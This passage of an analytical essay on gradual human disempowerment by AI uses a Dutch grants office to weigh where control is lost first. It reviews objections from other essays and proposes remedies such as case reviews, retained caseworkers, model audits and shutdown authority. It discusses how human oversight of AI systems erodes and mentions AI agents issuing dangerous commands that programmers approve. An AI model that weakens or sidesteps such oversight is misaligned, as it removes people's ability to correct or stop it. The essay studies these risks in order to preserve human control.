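One prediction is that people lose control first in routinized work. The ten clerks have never had to judge whether a decision is right, so they won't start when AI makes the decisions. The office may have no procedure for a clerk who disagrees. Managers also see little to lose in such work, so they may hand it to AI early and without much discussion. Bovens and Zouridis report that the Dutch never explicitly debated whether they wanted the grants office to change as it did.

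The opposite prediction is that AI takes little control away from people in routinized work, because they had little left. If a model replaces the ten clerks, applicants get the same decisions under the same rules. On this view, people lose far more control when AI replaces the five managers, or the doctors, lawyers and senior officials whose judgment employers never routinized.

The choice between these predictions depends partly on how researchers measure control. Suppose a scripted office grants exceptions in 1% of cases before adopting AI and 0.2% after, while an office where caseworkers have discretion goes from 10% to 6%. Exceptions fall by 80% in the scripted office and 40% in the other, which seems to support the first prediction. But with 20,000 applicants a year at each office, the scripted one grants 160 fewer exceptions and the other grants 800 fewer. A study that reports only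 the percentage decline could therefore misidentify which office has the bigger problem.

The second prediction seems more accurate. Officials in the Dutch grants office had lost nearly all their discretion by 1986, so they would have little left to lose if the office introduced a model today. Habits of obedience also can't explain why programmers approve an AI agent's dangerous commands.

However, routinization is less harmless than the second prediction implies. A government would have to replace or overrule 40 people to remove human judgment from the original office, but only five after routinization. Routinization may therefore make a larger loss of control easier later, even if AI takes little control from the clerks themselves. It also removes the jobs in which future managers would have learned to judge cases, and falling entry-level hiring could do the same in other professions.

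### Objections to gradual disempowerment

#### Owners and officials keep their legal power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, accepts that AI could end most wages but points out that the income would then go to the people who own the AI systems. These owners could have AI invest their money for them. Governments could tax the profits, and presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small number of people. Its guess is that everyone losing power, despite AI that does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want.

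Kulveit replied in the discussion below the essay that legal power can become ceremonial. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, works in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament replaced James II. The example shows that formal and real power can separate, but it is poor evidence that this happens unnoticed.

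The disagreement matters less to an ordinary citizen than it seems. The essay grants that states could lose their reason to serve citizens whose work they don't need. Someone who depends on the housing office is hardly better off because a few executives and ministers still have control. Relying on capital is also riskier than relying on wages, as another reply to the essay points out. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have no way to replace it.

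#### Competition may reward accountable firms

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose out to those without it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests there is also pressure in the other direction, because people with money will prefer AI that is good for them. For example, a bank whose AI loses customers' savings should soon have fewer customers.

Whether companies and governments keep human checks depends largely on who pays for mistakes. If a human check costs $5 and catches one extra mistake in every 200 decisions, the company spends $1,000 for each mistake it catches. It will keep the check if a mistake costs it more than that in refunds, lawsuits or lost business. A bank that sends money to the wrong account may easily lose more. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $300 claim may lose nothing, because most patients won't appeal. Competition may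 therefore protect oversight where customers notice mistakes and can leave, but people who need housing benefit can apply only to the government.

#### Job loss need not mean political loss

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, which is a good reason to doubt that political influence depends only on work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work, and that no democracy has existed with almost everyone retired.

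Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain unions, parties, protests and people who change their minds. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of what AI might do could itself provoke a sudden political conflict long before the worst happens.

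This is a fair criticism of any scenario that treats decline as automatic. But opposition needs some source of power. The Meta employees who won concessions on keystroke logging were hard to replace. If people organize before AI can do their jobs, they may win protections they couldn't get later. The timing of opposition could therefore matter more than whether it eventually happens.

#### Some other institution will fix it

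Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people answer each part of the argument by pointing to a different institution. They say that the state will redistribute money if workers lose their wages, that democratic culture will correct the state if it stops responding to citizens, and that markets or regulation might help if culture drifts. Each answer is reasonable, but all these institutions may be coming to depend less on people at the same time. Redistribution can make the problem worse, because citizens who live on payments from the state have less leverage over it than citizens whose taxes fund it.

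*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that laws would protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their leverage, but that this protection would depend on whoever enforces the laws. If AI systems enforce them, people have to trust those systems. A law requiring human control is still useful, but it is more useful if the courts and inspection agencies that enforce it employ people who can act without AI.

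### Remedies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests waiting, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Waiting is sensible if people can still reverse the problem when they notice it, but it works badly if they lose the ability to respond, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The best remedies for now are probably those that preserve this ability without requiring people to give up much.

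#### If control goes first in routinized work

If this prediction is right, the office should give some discretion back to frontline staff. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when a rule produces an unjust result, and a guarantee that a staff member will review anyone's case on request. In the imaginary office, if 5% of applicants asked for a review and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

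The people who most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one. Zouridis and colleagues begin their chapter with the film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack can't cope with the online benefit forms. The office should therefore also review some cases at random. Staff who have only ever entered forms would need training in how to judge a case and the authority to change the result. To avoid a return to the unequal treatment of the past, staff should have to write down their reasons, and someone should compare how they treat different groups.

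#### If the serious loss comes higher up

In this case, protecting the clerks' discretion would address little of the danger, and governments should concentrate on the people who design and direct the system. Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to review how agencies turn laws into software, perhaps with help from a national audit office. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens can check them and challenge them in court.

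Publishing the rules works when a system has rules that people can read. An applicant would learn nothing from the billions of numbers inside a language model. An auditor would have to test the model instead, for example by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed. Such tests would be essential for a model trained on old decisions, since a model trained on those of the old Dutch grants office might also give girls less.

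Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. That person's budget and career shouldn't depend on keeping it running, and they should be protected from dismissal for using the power in good faith. But authority isn't enough if stopping the system means that nobody gets their rent paid. The office receives about 400 applications a week. If it has kept eight of its 40 caseworkers, they can decide 80 a week. A shutdown then adds about 320 cases a week to the backlog, but the eight can still help people who are about to lose their homes. With no caseworkers left, a responsible official might let a faulty model run because stopping it looks worse.

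Eight caseworkers at $60,000 a year each cost $480,000, or $24 per application. They would have to decide real cases regularly to stay in practice. The office could give them a random fifth of applications, which would also let it regularly compare their decisions with the model's. A finance minister looking for savings may wrongly see this work as wasteful.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes protecting the budgets of institutions that prepare for long-term problems, so that governments can't divert the money in every crisis. It also proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI is faster, because people who stop deliberating forget how. In the paper's simulation, weaker safeguards only delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions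 and are weak evidence about the real world, but the proposals don't rely on them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. Human control is more likely to last in institutions without competitors. A benefits office can keep extra caseworkers for decades without losing applicants to a rival, but a trading firm that keeps slow human approval may lose its business, and an army that does so may lose a war. Human control in trading or warfare is therefore unlikely to last unless competitors face the same limits, which for armies means an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.
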